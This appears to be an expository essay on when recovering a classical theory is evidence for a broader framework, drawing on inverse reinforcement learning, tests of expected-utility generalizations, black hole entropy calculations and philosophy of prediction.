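By the looser standard, the Boltzmann assumption is acceptable for any behavior that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. A strong habit breaks this condition. Suppose the same person has a default of 0.1 for tea and 0.9 for coffee. The free-energy model then gives tea a probability of 0.23. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann rule with no default infers that the person values coffee 1.2 more than tea, when the person actually prefers tea.

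The assumption of optimal behavior, which is the zero-temperature case, does worse. Even when it is correct, it never identifies the full ranking of policies, and it is not robust to any error by either standard. Inferring goals is therefore least robust to error in the limit where these models recover the classical theory.

These results treat a reward function as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the size of the error, and find that a very slight mistake about behavior can produce a very large mistake about the reward. This can happen with rare actions. Suppose a disastrous act is worth 20 less than the safe one. At β = 1, a person who follows the Boltzmann rule chooses it about twice in a billion decisions. If the person also takes it by accident once in a thousand decisions,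 overall behavior hardly changes, but a learner that attributes the accidents to preference infers that the disastrous act is worth only 6.9 less than the safe one.

The learner could not tell from a good fit that the choice model is wrong. Skalse and Abate note that the Boltzmann rule, given some reward function, exactly predicts any behavior in which every action has nonzero probability. A free reward function can therefore compensate for errors in the choice model, just as a free default or free noise can.

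Changing the environment is a more useful test, but the inferred reward may fail it even when the choice model is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to wider classes of choice models and to learners that carry a reward function from one environment to another. The earlier paper had already shown that none of the three standard assumptions guarantees the correct optimal policies when the consequences of actions change.

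Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A person who values A at 1 and B at 0 presses it as often as one who values A at 0 and B at 1, because its expected value is 0.5 for both. If the button later leads to A 90% of the time, pressing it is worth 0.9 to the first person and 0.1 to the second. A learner that watched the first person but inferred the second person's values would then choose a guaranteed 0.5 over pressing the button.

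## Do generalizations of expected utility earn their extra freedom?

Economists have proposed many alternatives to expected utility and, since the mid-1980s, have tested them on thousands of choices. Nearly all of these theories contain expected utility as a special case, so recovering it could not distinguish between them. Economists instead asked whether a theory's extra parameters improve its predictions enough to justify the extra behavior they allow.

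A close fit does not show whether a theory's extra freedom is justified. An investigator fits a theory by picking the parameter values that match the data best. If the theory contains expected utility as a special case, the classical values are among the options, so the theory always fits the same data at least as well as expected utility does. This is true even of the letter-count theory, which reduces to expected utility when θ is 0.

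### What a free parameter costs

Suppose a coin lands heads 52 times in 100 flips. In one theory, the probability of heads, p, is exactly 0.5. A larger theory includes this one as a special case but lets p be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The larger theory's best-fitting value, p = 0.52, makes the result 1.08 times as probable as p = 0.5 does.

But nobody who held the larger theory knew before the flips that 0.52 would fit best. We therefore judge its prediction by averaging the probability of the result over all the values of p it allowed. With a uniform prior, this average is the same for every number of heads from 0 to 100, so it is 1/101, or 0.0099. The fixed value p = 0.5 gives 52 heads a probability of 0.0735, so the result favors the smaller theory by 7.4 to 1.

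If the coin had landed heads 65 times, the larger theory would still have given the result a probability of 0.0099, but p = 0.5 would have given it only 0.00086. That result would have favored the larger theory by 11 to 1.

| Heads in 100 flips | Gain in fit from the best p | Occam factor | Theory favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1.08 times | 0.12 | p = 0.5, by 7.4 to 1 |
| 65 | 97 times | 0.12 | p free, by 11 to 1 |

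The *Occam factor* is the average probability of the result divided by its probability at the best value of p. It is small when most of the prior weight lies on values that fit badly. Here the free parameter lowers the odds by a factor of about eight in both cases, and the gain in fit outweighs this only with 65 heads. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler 2026) traces the term to 1992 work by Jefferys and Berger and by MacKay. The odds in the last column are likelihood ratios, as in the earlier analysis of recoveries, but they come from observations that either theory could have predicted badly.

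The penalty for the extra freedom depends on the prior. If the larger theory spreads p evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, then 52 heads favor the fixed value by only 1.6 to 1, and 65 heads favor the free one by 9 to 1. If the prior instead puts 99% of its weight on values of p above 0.9 and spreads the remaining 1% over the rest, the larger theory still contains p = 0.5, but 52 heads favor the fixed value by about 670 to 1.

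### Weighting probabilities

Economists usually test generalizations of expected utility with lotteries. A lottery's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount a person would accept in its place. Suppose a lottery pays 20 francs with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the utility of z francs is z^α. Under expected utility, the certainty equivalent is then 20 × p^(1/α). Setting α = 1 gives 20p, the lottery's expected value.

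*Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, makes two changes. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and they replace each probability with a decision weight. In a common form of the later version, cumulative prospect theory, the weight on the larger of two gains is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Raising δ raises all the weights. Setting γ = δ = 1 gives w(p) = p, so the theory recovers expected utility.

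Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of *disappointment aversion* assumes that people dislike an outcome that falls short of what the same gamble might have paid. If the better prize has probability p, its weight is p/(1 + (1 − p)η). A positive η lowers this weight below p, and η = 0 recovers expected utility.

In a 2003 experiment in Zurich, subjects valued a 95% chance of 20 francs at an average of 15.16 francs, well below its expected value of 19. Expected utility can match this with α = 0.185, but the same α makes a 5% chance of 20 francs worth less than a hundredth of a franc. Cumulative prospect theory can give reasonable values to both lotteries. With α = 0.90, γ = 0.43 and δ = 0.86, which researchers estimated for most subjects in a later Zurich experiment, they are worth 14.6 and 3.3 francs. Disappointment aversion can't both underweight the large probability and overweight the small one, because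 η either lowers all the weights or raises them all.

### Two comparisons from 1994

*Econometrica* published two large comparisons of such theories in the same issue in 1994. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, analyzed 23 data sets with several thousand choices. Earlier researchers had usually counted the answers consistent with each theory and ignored patterns in the rest. Camerer and Harless instead estimated how probable the full set of answers was under each theory, allowing for mistakes.

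They found that mixed fanning, prospect theory, expected utility and expected value offered the best trade-offs between parsimony and fit. Mixed fanning concerns gambles over three fixed prizes. Under expected utility, a person always demands the same increase in the chance of the best prize to accept a given increase in the chance of the worst. Mixed fanning allows this rate to rise over some ranges of gambles and fall over others as the gambles get better.

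By this standard, prospect theory's extra parameters were therefore justified, while expected utility remained a reasonable choice for readers who value parsimony more. The ranking depended heavily on the gambles. Expected utility fit poorly when the two gambles in a pair had different possible prizes and better when they had the same ones.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked subjects to choose between two gambles in each of 100 questions, then asked the same 100 questions on a second occasion. They fit the theories to each subject separately and compared them using likelihood-ratio tests and the Akaike criterion. For many subjects, they could not show that several of the generalizations were better than expected utility.

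The Akaike criterion scores a theory by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the fitted theory assigns to the data, then subtracting the number of estimated parameters. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. The coin's free parameter would fail this test with 52 heads and pass it with 65.

### One parameter or forty?

In *Comparing Theories*, Hey (1999) applied both approaches to two new experiments. In one, 222 people answered 15 questions about pairs of gambles, so there were 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns of answers. Expected utility allowed only seven of them. A rank-dependent theory, which weights probabilities much like cumulative prospect theory but treats gains and losses alike, allowed 47.

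Under Camerer and Harless's approach, the investigator estimates the share of people who truly have each allowed pattern, along with a single error rate. That requires seven parameters for expected utility and 47 for the rank-dependent theory. The log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data) was −985 for expected utility and −972 for the rank-dependent theory. The generalization improved the log-likelihood by 13 but needed 40 more parameters, so the comparison favored expected utility.

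Hey and Orme's approach instead gives each person their own utilities and their own amount of noise. Apart from the noise, expected utility then needs one parameter per person and the rank-dependent theory needs two. The price of the same generalization fell from 40 parameters for the whole group to one for each person. Hey also let different people follow different theories, with these results:

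| Experiment | People | Best fit by expected value | Best fit by expected utility | Best fit by one of five generalizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 choices between pairs | 222 | 13 | 131 | 78 |
| Ranking 11 gambles | 125 | 42 | 25 | 58 |

When Hey fitted the same theory to everyone but let each person have their own parameters, a generalization performed best in both experiments. A single theory for everyone has to fit the minority who violate expected utility, so it benefits from parameters that most people don't need. Hey concluded that economists should keep expected utility and at least some of its generalizations, since expected utility was best for some people and a generalization was best for others.

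In a survey for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Starmer (2000) was more favorable to probability weighting. He judged that a single added weighting parameter could significantly improve on expected utility for simple choices between gambles. In one of the studies he cites, expected utility was the best model for only about 20% of subjects.

### Freedom in the wrong place

Extra parameters help only if they let a theory account for what people do, and many generalizations fail this test for insurance. Suppose someone would pay 100 francs for full insurance, and an insurer offers a policy with a 1% chance of not paying a valid claim. Expected utility implies that this policy should be worth about 99 francs to them, but people in surveys demand a much larger discount.

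Starmer reports that Segal and Spivak traced this kind of failure to the smoothness of expected utility, which implies that people are nearly indifferent to small risks. Many generalizations are smooth in the same way and fail for the same reason. Theories with decision weights can avoid this failure, because a person who gives the 1% chance a weight well above 1% will demand a large discount. All these theories contain expected utility as a special case, but only some have the kind of extra freedom needed to explain this evidence.

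Some other behavior is inconsistent with most of the generalizations. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two gambles, one at least as good as the other in every respect.

| Gamble | Win $45 | Win $30 | Nothing | Lose $10 | Lose $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 7% | 0 | 90% | 1% | 2% |
| Worse | 6% | 1% | 90% | 0 | 3% |

Fifty-eight percent chose the worse gamble. When the researchers split the outcomes so that people could compare them one by one, all 88 subjects chose the better gamble. Cumulative prospect theory and most of its rivals rule out choosing the worse one, so no parameter values can make them fit the majority's choice. The original version of prospect theory could allow that choice, and Starmer notes that economists had treated this as a defect.

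Regret theory lets people care about what they would have received from the option they rejected, and it reduces to expected utility when they don't. Unlike expected utility, it predicts that people will sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Experimenters found such cycles in the predicted direction. Later experiments by Starmer and Sugden confirmed the cycles but ruled out several explanations, including regret theory's.

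### How much does a theory rule out?

Hey's two counts show that a theory's number of parameters depends on how the investigator describes it. Even once the description is fixed, that number can be a poor guide to flexibility. The "strength of will" constant introduced earlier adds a parameter but never changes a choice. A single parameter can also allow everything, as in the second theory below.

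Suppose a person puts a value between 0 and 1 on each of two lotteries. Under one theory, the two values are equal but can be any number in that range. Under another, the odd-numbered decimal digits of a parameter θ give the first value and the even-numbered digits give the second. Each theory has one parameter, but the equal-value theory excludes almost every pair of values, while the digit theory can match any pair exactly.

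Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, developed a measure that detects this difference. *The Review of Economics and Statistics* published the work in 2026. To find a model's *restrictiveness*, they generate random behavior that meets some minimal conditions, such as preferring more money to less. They fit the model to each random data set and compute

(error of the best-fitting version of the model) / (error of a naive prediction).

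Restrictiveness is the average of this ratio. It is 0 for a model that fits all the random behavior perfectly and 1 for a model that never does better than the naive prediction.

Suppose the naive prediction is 0.5 for both lotteries. If the random values are 0.7 and 0.9, the equal-value theory does best by predicting 0.8 for both. Its squared errors sum to 0.02, and those of the naive prediction sum to 0.20, so the ratio is 0.1. If the values are 0.2 and 0.8, the theory can do no better than the naive prediction, and the ratio is 1. The equal-value theory's restrictiveness is the average of this ratio over all pairs of values, which is 0.5. The digit theory has a restrictiveness of 0.

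A theory can be restrictive and wrong, so Fudenberg and colleagues pair this measure with one for real data. *Completeness*, which Fudenberg developed with Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, is

(error of the naive prediction − error of the model) / (error of the naive prediction − lowest achievable error).

People differ and answer inconsistently, so even the best prediction leaves some error. A completeness of 1 means the model predicts as well as possible from the features it uses, even if its remaining error is large.

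The usual methods of model selection are not substitutes for measuring restrictiveness. The Akaike criterion uses only the observed data and the number of parameters. Cross-validation guards against overfitting by fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on another. But Fudenberg and colleagues point out that cross-validation tends to favor more flexible models as the data set grows, and a model flexible enough to fit any behavior will eventually do well.

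In one study, cumulative prospect theory with three parameters captured nearly all the predictable variation in people's responses to a set of 50 lotteries, but it also fit most of the randomly generated data well. Its success with real people was therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it looked. When the utility curve was fixed and only the two weighting parameters could vary, the theory performed about as well on the real data and was substantially more restrictive.

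They also compared models of how people play a game for the first time, using 466 games with three actions per player. In the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Logit level-1 is a Boltzmann choice rule for a player who expects the opponent to act at random. The two models have the same number of parameters, but logit level-1 was more restrictive and fit real play better. Both models exclude most possible behavior, unlike the freest versions of quantal response equilibrium.

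### Four theories and 25 lotteries

Einsiedler applied these ideas to expected utility and two of its generalizations. Her data come from the 2003 Zurich experiment, in which 179 subjects gave certainty equivalents for 25 lotteries over gains. The naive prediction, the midpoint between a lottery's two prizes, has a mean squared error of 133.69. The best achievable prediction, the average answer to each lottery, has an error of 61.70. Expected utility, fitted to some subjects and tested on others, has an error of 89.31, so its completeness is (133.69 − 89.31)/(133.69 − 61.70) = 0.616.

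| Theory | Parameters | Restrictiveness of the formula | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with parameters from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | 0.484 | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.336 | 0.616 | 0.521 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.281 | 0.626 | 0.020 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.140 | 0.972 | 0.641 |

Her scale for restrictiveness differs from that of Fudenberg and colleagues. She draws each random certainty equivalent from anywhere between the two prizes, without requiring that people prefer better lotteries. She also divides by the error of the worst possible rule instead of a naive one, so always predicting the midpoint scores 0.25.

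On this measure, a theory that contains expected utility can never be more restrictive than expected utility, because its extra options can only bring it closer to each random data set. Proving that a new theory recovers expected utility therefore guarantees that it rules out no more behavior than expected utility does, and it has to make up for this with better predictions.

The extra freedom in cumulative prospect theory is justified when the model is fitted. It is less than half as restrictive as expected utility, but it removes almost all the avoidable error. Disappointment aversion is 0.055 less restrictive than expected utility and only 0.010 more complete. That gain in completeness is small compared with standard errors of about 0.06, so the extra parameter hardly helps with these lotteries.

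### Choosing the parameters in advance

Fitting gives a theory an advantage because it uses some of the behavior the theory is supposed to explain. Einsiedler's last test removes this advantage by drawing the parameters from a distribution based on earlier studies. She scores each draw against the Zurich data and averages the errors. For cumulative prospect theory, the distribution is based on a meta-analysis of 812 estimates from 166 papers. For expected utility, she uses the same distribution for α.

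Expected utility's completeness drops only from 0.616 to 0.521, while disappointment aversion's falls from 0.626 to 0.020, hardly better than guessing the midpoint. So a theory that contains expected utility can predict worse than expected utility does. Cumulative prospect theory keeps about two thirds of its fitted completeness and still scores highest. Earlier research had also narrowed its parameters enough to exclude most of what the formula allows. When Einsiedler combines both sources of restrictiveness, cumulative prospect theory scores 0.956 and expected utility 0.877, though this ranking depends on how she weights them.

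The results depend heavily on the choice of distribution. If every parameter value in the usual range is equally likely, all three theories predict worse than the midpoint, with completeness of −0.209 for expected utility, −0.495 for cumulative prospect theory and −0.827 for disappointment aversion. The distribution for disappointment aversion also rests on only three studies, so its score of 0.020 may partly reflect the lack of studies rather than a flaw in the formula. The leading theory may have an advantage because the meta-analysis behind it includes the Zurich experiment itself, although that is one paper among many.

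Einsiedler's scoring method also penalizes uncertainty more heavily than the Occam factor does. For the coin that landed heads 65 times, a value of p drawn at random from between 0 and 1 has a mean squared error of 0.106 relative to the observed frequency, while the fixed value 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0225. Her method would therefore favor the fixed value, even though the Bayesian comparison favors the free one by 11 to 1. Someone unsure about the parameters could average the predictions instead of relying on one draw. With all parameter values equally likely, the averaged prediction has a completeness of 0.811 for cumulative prospect theory, compared with 0.298 for expected utility.

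The ranking of disappointment aversion changes when the theories are tested on how answers vary between people instead of on the average answer. For this test, Einsiedler represents each theory by a few types of people, with parameters estimated from two other experiments. Cumulative prospect theory leads again with a completeness of 0.696, followed by disappointment aversion with 0.298 and expected utility with −0.064. Her single-author preprint relies on one main data set, so its finding about disappointment aversion needs confirmation. Cumulative prospect theory's lead on these gains is more secure because it appears in both kinds of test.

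That lead did not extend to losses. The same 179 subjects also valued 25 lotteries over losses, and Einsiedler again took parameters from earlier studies, this time from estimates for losses. All three theories with free parameters did worse than the midpoint. Cumulative prospect theory had a completeness of −0.293, mainly because fitting the subjects' answers required an α near 1.4, which earlier estimates had made very unlikely. The same formula reached 0.980 when fitted to the loss data. Averaged over gains and losses, expected value, which has no free parameters, scored 0.439, compared with 0.174 for cumulative prospect theory, 0.006 for expected utility and −1.012 for disappointment aversion.

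## When is recovering a known result strong evidence?

Recovering a classical theory is stronger evidence for a framework if the theorist did not use that theory to build the framework or set its parameters. The same issue arises when a theory is fitted to data. The same cumulative prospect theory formula matched Einsiedler's loss data well with fitted parameters but badly with parameters from earlier studies. A recovery also counts for more if the framework needs few assumptions, if it specifies in advance where the classical theory should hold, and if it makes new predictions that survive testing.

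### Results the theorist did not use

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if, when the theorist built the theory, nobody knew the result or people expected the opposite. By that standard no recovery could support a framework, because everyone already knows the classical theory. Elie Zahar proposed a looser standard in 1973, using the example of the shift in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein knew about but did not use to construct general relativity. Philosophers call a result *use-novel* for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it.

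John Worrall explains why use-novelty matters by separating a theory's core from its free parameters. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave in some medium. This core doesn't specify the wavelength of each color. Light from a sodium lamp produces bright and dark fringes after passing through two slits, and a physicist can calculate the wavelength from them. The fringes support this value for someone who already accepts the wave theory, but they don't support the theory itself.

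Worrall makes the same point about a creationist who holds that God created the fossils as we find them. The fossils are a good reason to prefer that version of creationism to others, but not a reason to accept creationism itself. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Worrall's more general complaint that any core idea can be part of a system with the right consequences, so those consequences cannot favor one core idea over another. Setting θ = 0 in the letter-count theory is an example. Agreement with expected utility is a reason to prefer that value if one already accepts the family of theories, but not a reason to accept the family.

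### Two calculations of black hole entropy

Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic states a system could be in. In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein argued that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. Stephen Hawking's work on black hole radiation then fixed the factor at one quarter, in units based on the constants of gravity and quantum mechanics. Neither of them identified the microscopic states, so physicists who propose a quantum theory of gravity try to count the states and see whether they get the same factor.

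In loop quantum gravity, area comes in discrete pieces whose size is proportional to a number γ, the Immirzi parameter, which the theory leaves open. A smaller γ means more pieces for the same area, and so more states. In the count that Barbero and Pranzetti (2022), in *Black Hole Entropy in Loop Quantum Gravity*, describe in most detail, the entropy of a large black hole is approximately

S = (0.237/γ) × A/4.

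Physicists obtained Hawking's result by setting γ to 0.237. If Hawking had found one eighth instead of one quarter, they could have set γ to 0.474. The factor of 1/4 is therefore not use-novel for the theory. The proportionality to area did not require a choice of γ, but it is a modest success because whenever a surface consists of pieces with separate states, each added piece multiplies the number of combinations and so adds to the logarithm.

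Strominger and Vafa, in *Microscopic Origin of the Bekenstein-Hawking Entropy*, reached the same factor in 1996 without a parameter to adjust. They worked in string theory, where the basic objects include strings and D-branes, surfaces on which strings can end. Their black hole carries two charges, Q_H and Q_F. Strominger calculated its horizon area from the equations of gravity, and a quarter of that area is

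2π × √(Q_H × Q_F²/2).

Vafa separately counted the states of a system of D-branes with the same charges. The logarithm of the number of states in such a system is about 2π × √(nc/6), where n is a momentum and c measures how many independent ways the system can vibrate. Here n = Q_H and c = 6 × (Q_F²/2 + 1), which gives

2π × √(Q_H × (Q_F²/2 + 1)).

With Q_H = 10,000 and Q_F²/2 = 100, the two results are 6,283 and 6,315, a difference of 0.5%. The relative difference shrinks as Q_F grows.

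This calculation could have failed. *Conceptual Analysis of Black Hole Entropy in String Theory* (De Haro, van Dongen and colleagues, 2019) reports that Strominger had already tried a different black hole and got a result that was off by a factor of 4/3. He did not publish that attempt, but other physicists found the same mismatch. In 1996 Horowitz, Maldacena and Strominger wrote that a general failure to match would have been "a serious blow" to string theory's claim to be a complete theory of quantum gravity. Gerard 't Hooft, a critic of string theory, said he had not expected the success.

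### Replies on both sides

Critics can object that Strominger and Vafa chose a convenient case. They used a five-dimensional black hole because Vafa could not do the count in four dimensions. It is also extremal, meaning it has the least mass its charge allows. They count the states where gravity is too weak for a black hole to exist, then extend the answer to strong gravity. Supersymmetry, a symmetry between two classes of particles, keeps the number of states the same as gravity gets stronger. Strominger's earlier case lacked this protection, which explains the mismatch there. Identifying the D-branes with the black hole also relies on a conjecture.

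Choosing a case because it is solvable weakens the evidence less than choosing it because the answer is right. Within about two years, physicists had extended the result to spinning, four-dimensional and non-extremal black holes. But nobody has confirmed string theory's account of black holes by observation, or measured the entropy that it recovers. The match is good evidence that string theory's agreement with Hawking's calculation is not a coincidence, but weaker evidence that the theory describes our universe.

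Defenders of loop quantum gravity can reply that the same γ must work for every black hole, so fixing it on one leaves the others as tests. *Immirzi Ambiguity in the Kinematics of Quantum General Relativity* challenges this reply on the grounds that physicists do the calculation one horizon area at a time and could in principle pick a new γ for each. The proposed remedy is to show that changing γ only changes the scale. In *On the value of the Immirzi parameter and the horizon entropy*, Pigozzo (2020) took the value 0.274 from large black holes, applied it to a tiny one and again found an entropy of about 0.25 × A. That check depends on first matching a classical area to one of the theory's discrete areas.

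The next term in the entropy formula, a multiple of the logarithm of the area, is a better test because γ does not affect it. Steven Carlip had argued from general symmetries that the coefficient should be −3/2, at least for black holes that don't rotate, but an early loop calculation gave −1/2. Later, physicists traced the difference to a slight overcounting of states, and their corrected count gives −3/2. They had independent grounds for the correction, but they made it after the conflict was known.

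That corrected count also needs γ to be 0.274 instead of 0.237 to give the factor of 1/4. Barbero and Pranzetti acknowledge that fixing γ this way "may seem unnatural", since γ doesn't affect the classical theory's observable quantities. They answer that in some formulations γ already matters at the edge of a region of space before quantization, so it is natural to have to fix its value. This explains why the theory has the parameter, but the factor of 1/4 is still fitted rather than predicted.

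An independent value of γ would do so. An earlier proposal in *Symmetry and entropy of black hole horizons* derived one from the frequencies at which a disturbed black hole vibrates. *The holographic principle and the Immirzi parameter of loop quantum gravity* (2015) gives this value as ln(3)/(2π√2), or about 0.124, which fits the entropy only if pieces of a particular size dominate the horizon. It also objects that nobody has fixed γ outside black holes. Barbero and Pranzetti mention a more encouraging model of a black hole's interior, in which space approaches a simple expanding form only if γ is 0.274. They also want an observational test. Other physicists have tried to remove the dependence on γ, for example by replacing γ with the imaginary number i. If one of these attempts succeeds without adding an adjustable quantity, the factor of 1/4 would become use-novel for loop quantum gravity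 too.

### Doing more with fewer assumptions

A poor framework is less likely to match several known results if it has few assumptions to adjust. For example, astronomers had long known that planets sometimes appear to reverse direction. In Copernicus's system, this follows from the core idea that the earth and the other planets orbit the sun, because the earth periodically passes other planets or they pass it. In Ptolemy's system, astronomers had to add smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjust them to fit the observations.

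A generalization can also be economical if it drops one assumption of the classical theory and establishes exactly what follows. Gilboa and Schmeidler did this for the maxmin rule in 1989. In their setting, an act assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. A mixture αf + (1 − α)h gives the agent, in every state, f's lottery with probability α and h's otherwise. The classical theory's *independence axiom* requires that, for any acts f, g and h and any α above 0 and below 1, f is better than g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h is better than αg + (1 − α)h.

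The maxmin agent who values a $100 bet on either color from Ellsberg's second urn at $40 violates the independence axiom. Suppose a fair coin is tossed after the draw to determine which bet counts. This mixture pays $100 with probability one half whatever the color of the ball, so the agent values it at $50. Under independence, it should be worth $40, the same as either bet. The agent is indifferent between the two bets, so replacing one with the other in the mixture should not change its value, and mixing a bet with itself leaves it unchanged.

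Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker requirements:

- *Certainty independence.* The independence axiom holds when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as f.

The new framework keeps four other axioms from the classical theory. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. Preferences are continuous, so small changes in a mixture don't cause jumps. If one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, that act is at least as good overall. The agent strictly prefers at least one act to another.

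They prove that an agent satisfies all six axioms if and only if it follows the maxmin rule with some credal set. The agent's preferences determine this set uniquely. The set has one member exactly when the full independence axiom holds.

The axioms separate maxmin from other rules that recover expected utility when the set has one member:

| Rule for a credal set | Axiom it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
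| Highest expected utility | Uncertainty aversion | The two bets are worth $60 each, but the mixture is worth $50 |
| Average of lowest and highest | Uncertainty aversion | For the earlier urn of three colors, bets on red and yellow rate 0.35 each, but an equal mixture rates 0.34 |
| Split | An act that is better in every state is better overall | Taking the umbrella, worth 5 in any weather, rates below 4 units of enjoyment in any weather |
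| Maximality | The agent can compare any two acts | The two umbrella acts remain unranked |

The letter-count theory does not fit this setting at all, because an act's name is not part of its definition.

A designer who picks a rule directly could have picked any of these rules. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow only maxmin, so a critic who rejects maxmin has to reject at least one axiom and can say which. Their framework was still certain to recover expected utility, because every classical agent satisfies the weaker axioms. The theorem adds the information that only maxmin agents satisfy them.

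A uniqueness theorem also does not show that its axioms are true. If an agent is indifferent between two acts and instead finds a mixture of them no better than either, a parallel theorem yields the rule of maximizing the highest expected utility. A theorist can look for axioms that produce a rule they like, just as they can look for a definition that recovers the classical theory. Each axiom therefore needs its own argument, as the additivity axiom did for the free-energy model.

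Certainty independence, for example, requires an agent to stay equally cautious as the stakes shrink. An agent indifferent between the bet on red and $40 must also be indifferent between a 1% chance of holding that bet and a 1% chance of $40. Someone might reasonably stop worrying about the unknown odds when the bet almost certainly won't count. The theorem also doesn't fix the size of the credal set, so it covers an agent that allows every possible distribution as well as one that allows only a few.

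### Measuring the parameter independently

Special relativity recovers Newton's mechanics at low speeds and also predicts how much the two differ at any speed. A moving clock runs slow by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. Physicists can measure both speeds without relying on the slowing itself. At 30 kilometers per second, roughly the earth's speed around the sun, the factor exceeds 1 by about five parts in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light it is 1.25. If the theory were wrong, measurements at many speeds in between could show it.

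Strominger and Vafa identify the black hole by its two charges and state that the classical formula should be reliable only when both are large. In optics, physicists can fit the wavelength to the results of the two-slit experiment, then use it to predict the pattern from a single slit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall holds that a successful single-slit prediction supports the wave theory itself.

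The inverse temperature β usually has no such independent measurement. Ortega and Stocker estimated it from the same choices that their model was meant to explain. A stronger test would be to estimate β at each time limit from one set of decisions, then use those estimates to predict the choices in a new set where the experimenter controls the utilities.

Credal sets allow a similar test. Suppose an experimenter tells people that an urn of 100 red and black balls contains at least 40 of each. If their credal sets contain exactly the probabilities consistent with this information, and they value money linearly, the maxmin rule predicts that they will value a $100 bet on either color at $40. With at least 45 of each, the predicted value rises to $45, and with exactly 50 it reaches the classical $50. If the experimenter instead inferred the range of probabilities from the prices people gave,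 maxmin could fit any price from $0 to $50 that was the same for both colors, so the fit would be no evidence for the rule. The test also assumes that people's credal sets match what they have been told, and a failure might refute that assumption instead of the rule.

### New predictions that survive testing

Lakatos judged a series of theories by whether each new one has *excess content*, meaning consequences that its predecessor lacks. He called a research program theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of these predictions. General relativity predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what a Newtonian calculation gives. Astronomers tested this prediction during the 1919 eclipse, and their measurements could have contradicted general relativity even though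 it recovers Newton's theory in the appropriate limit.

Deciding whether a prediction has survived a test can take judgment. The 1919 expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe each produced a result that supported Einstein, but a second result from Brazil appeared to contradict him. The astronomers discarded it because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends their decision, while Hudson argues there were legitimate reasons to question it.

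A theorist can increase a theory's content by adding an unrelated claim, so excess content is not valuable by itself. Zahar separated hypotheses with no new consequences from those whose new consequences nobody has confirmed, and called both ad hoc. The hypothesis that an undetectable crystal stores an agent's utilities belongs to the first group. The letter-count theory has new consequences, such as the prediction that renaming an act can change what an agent chooses, but nobody has any reason to believe them.

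Lakatos's standard is harder to apply to a normative framework, which recommends choices instead of predicting them. One kind of excess content is a guarantee the classical theory does not provide, such as infra-Bayesianism's regret bounds against an adversary. Another is good performance in environments the designers did not use when choosing the framework's definitions.

Producing many new theorems is not enough. Lakatos applied his standard to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's formal program on inductive reasoning and, by Hartmann's account, judged that it had degenerated because it dealt with ever more specific internal problems and moved away from its original goals. By this standard, a theorem about infra-Bayesianism supports the infra-Bayesian program more if it helps with non-realizability, the problem Kosoy and Appel set out to solve, than if it answers a question that arises only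 from the framework's own definitions.

### Should a theory's history affect its support?

Suppose two theorists publish identical equations, and only one of them used a known result to find them. It would be odd if the equations had more support in one paper than in the other. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin objects that a theorist's hopes and intentions don't seem to bear on a theory's standing. John Maynard Keynes thought predictions seem to carry special weight only because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and those grounds provide the extra support.

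Using data to build a hypothesis can also be harmless. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. If 300 of 1,000 random draws are black, the draws are good evidence that about 30% of the tickets are black, even though they also suggested that hypothesis. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who averages a class's test scores. The teacher has excellent evidence for the class average, although the claim came directly from the scores.

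These examples refute the idea that data can never support a hypothesis built to fit them, but they don't make easy recoveries stronger evidence. In Howson's example, we already accept a model of random drawing and use the draws only to choose a proportion within it. In the teacher's case, the scores determine the average by definition. In a dispute about a new framework, we haven't yet agreed on the model itself.

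Worrall answers Leplin by asking whether the theorist *needed* the result to build the theory, regardless of whether they used it. If the theory can be reached without presupposing the result, the result fully supports it. The two theorists with identical equations then get the same support, and the history of how each reached them is only a clue to whether the result was needed.

Patrick Maher's example shows when predicting a result in advance is a useful clue. One person watches 99 coin flips with no apparent pattern, recites them and predicts that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. We trust the second person's last prediction more, because the chance of guessing 99 flips is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so they probably have a reliable method. Marc Lange changes the example so that the flips alternate between tails and heads. Now both people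 seem about equally credible, since anyone can see the pattern. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher has found no scientifically important way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

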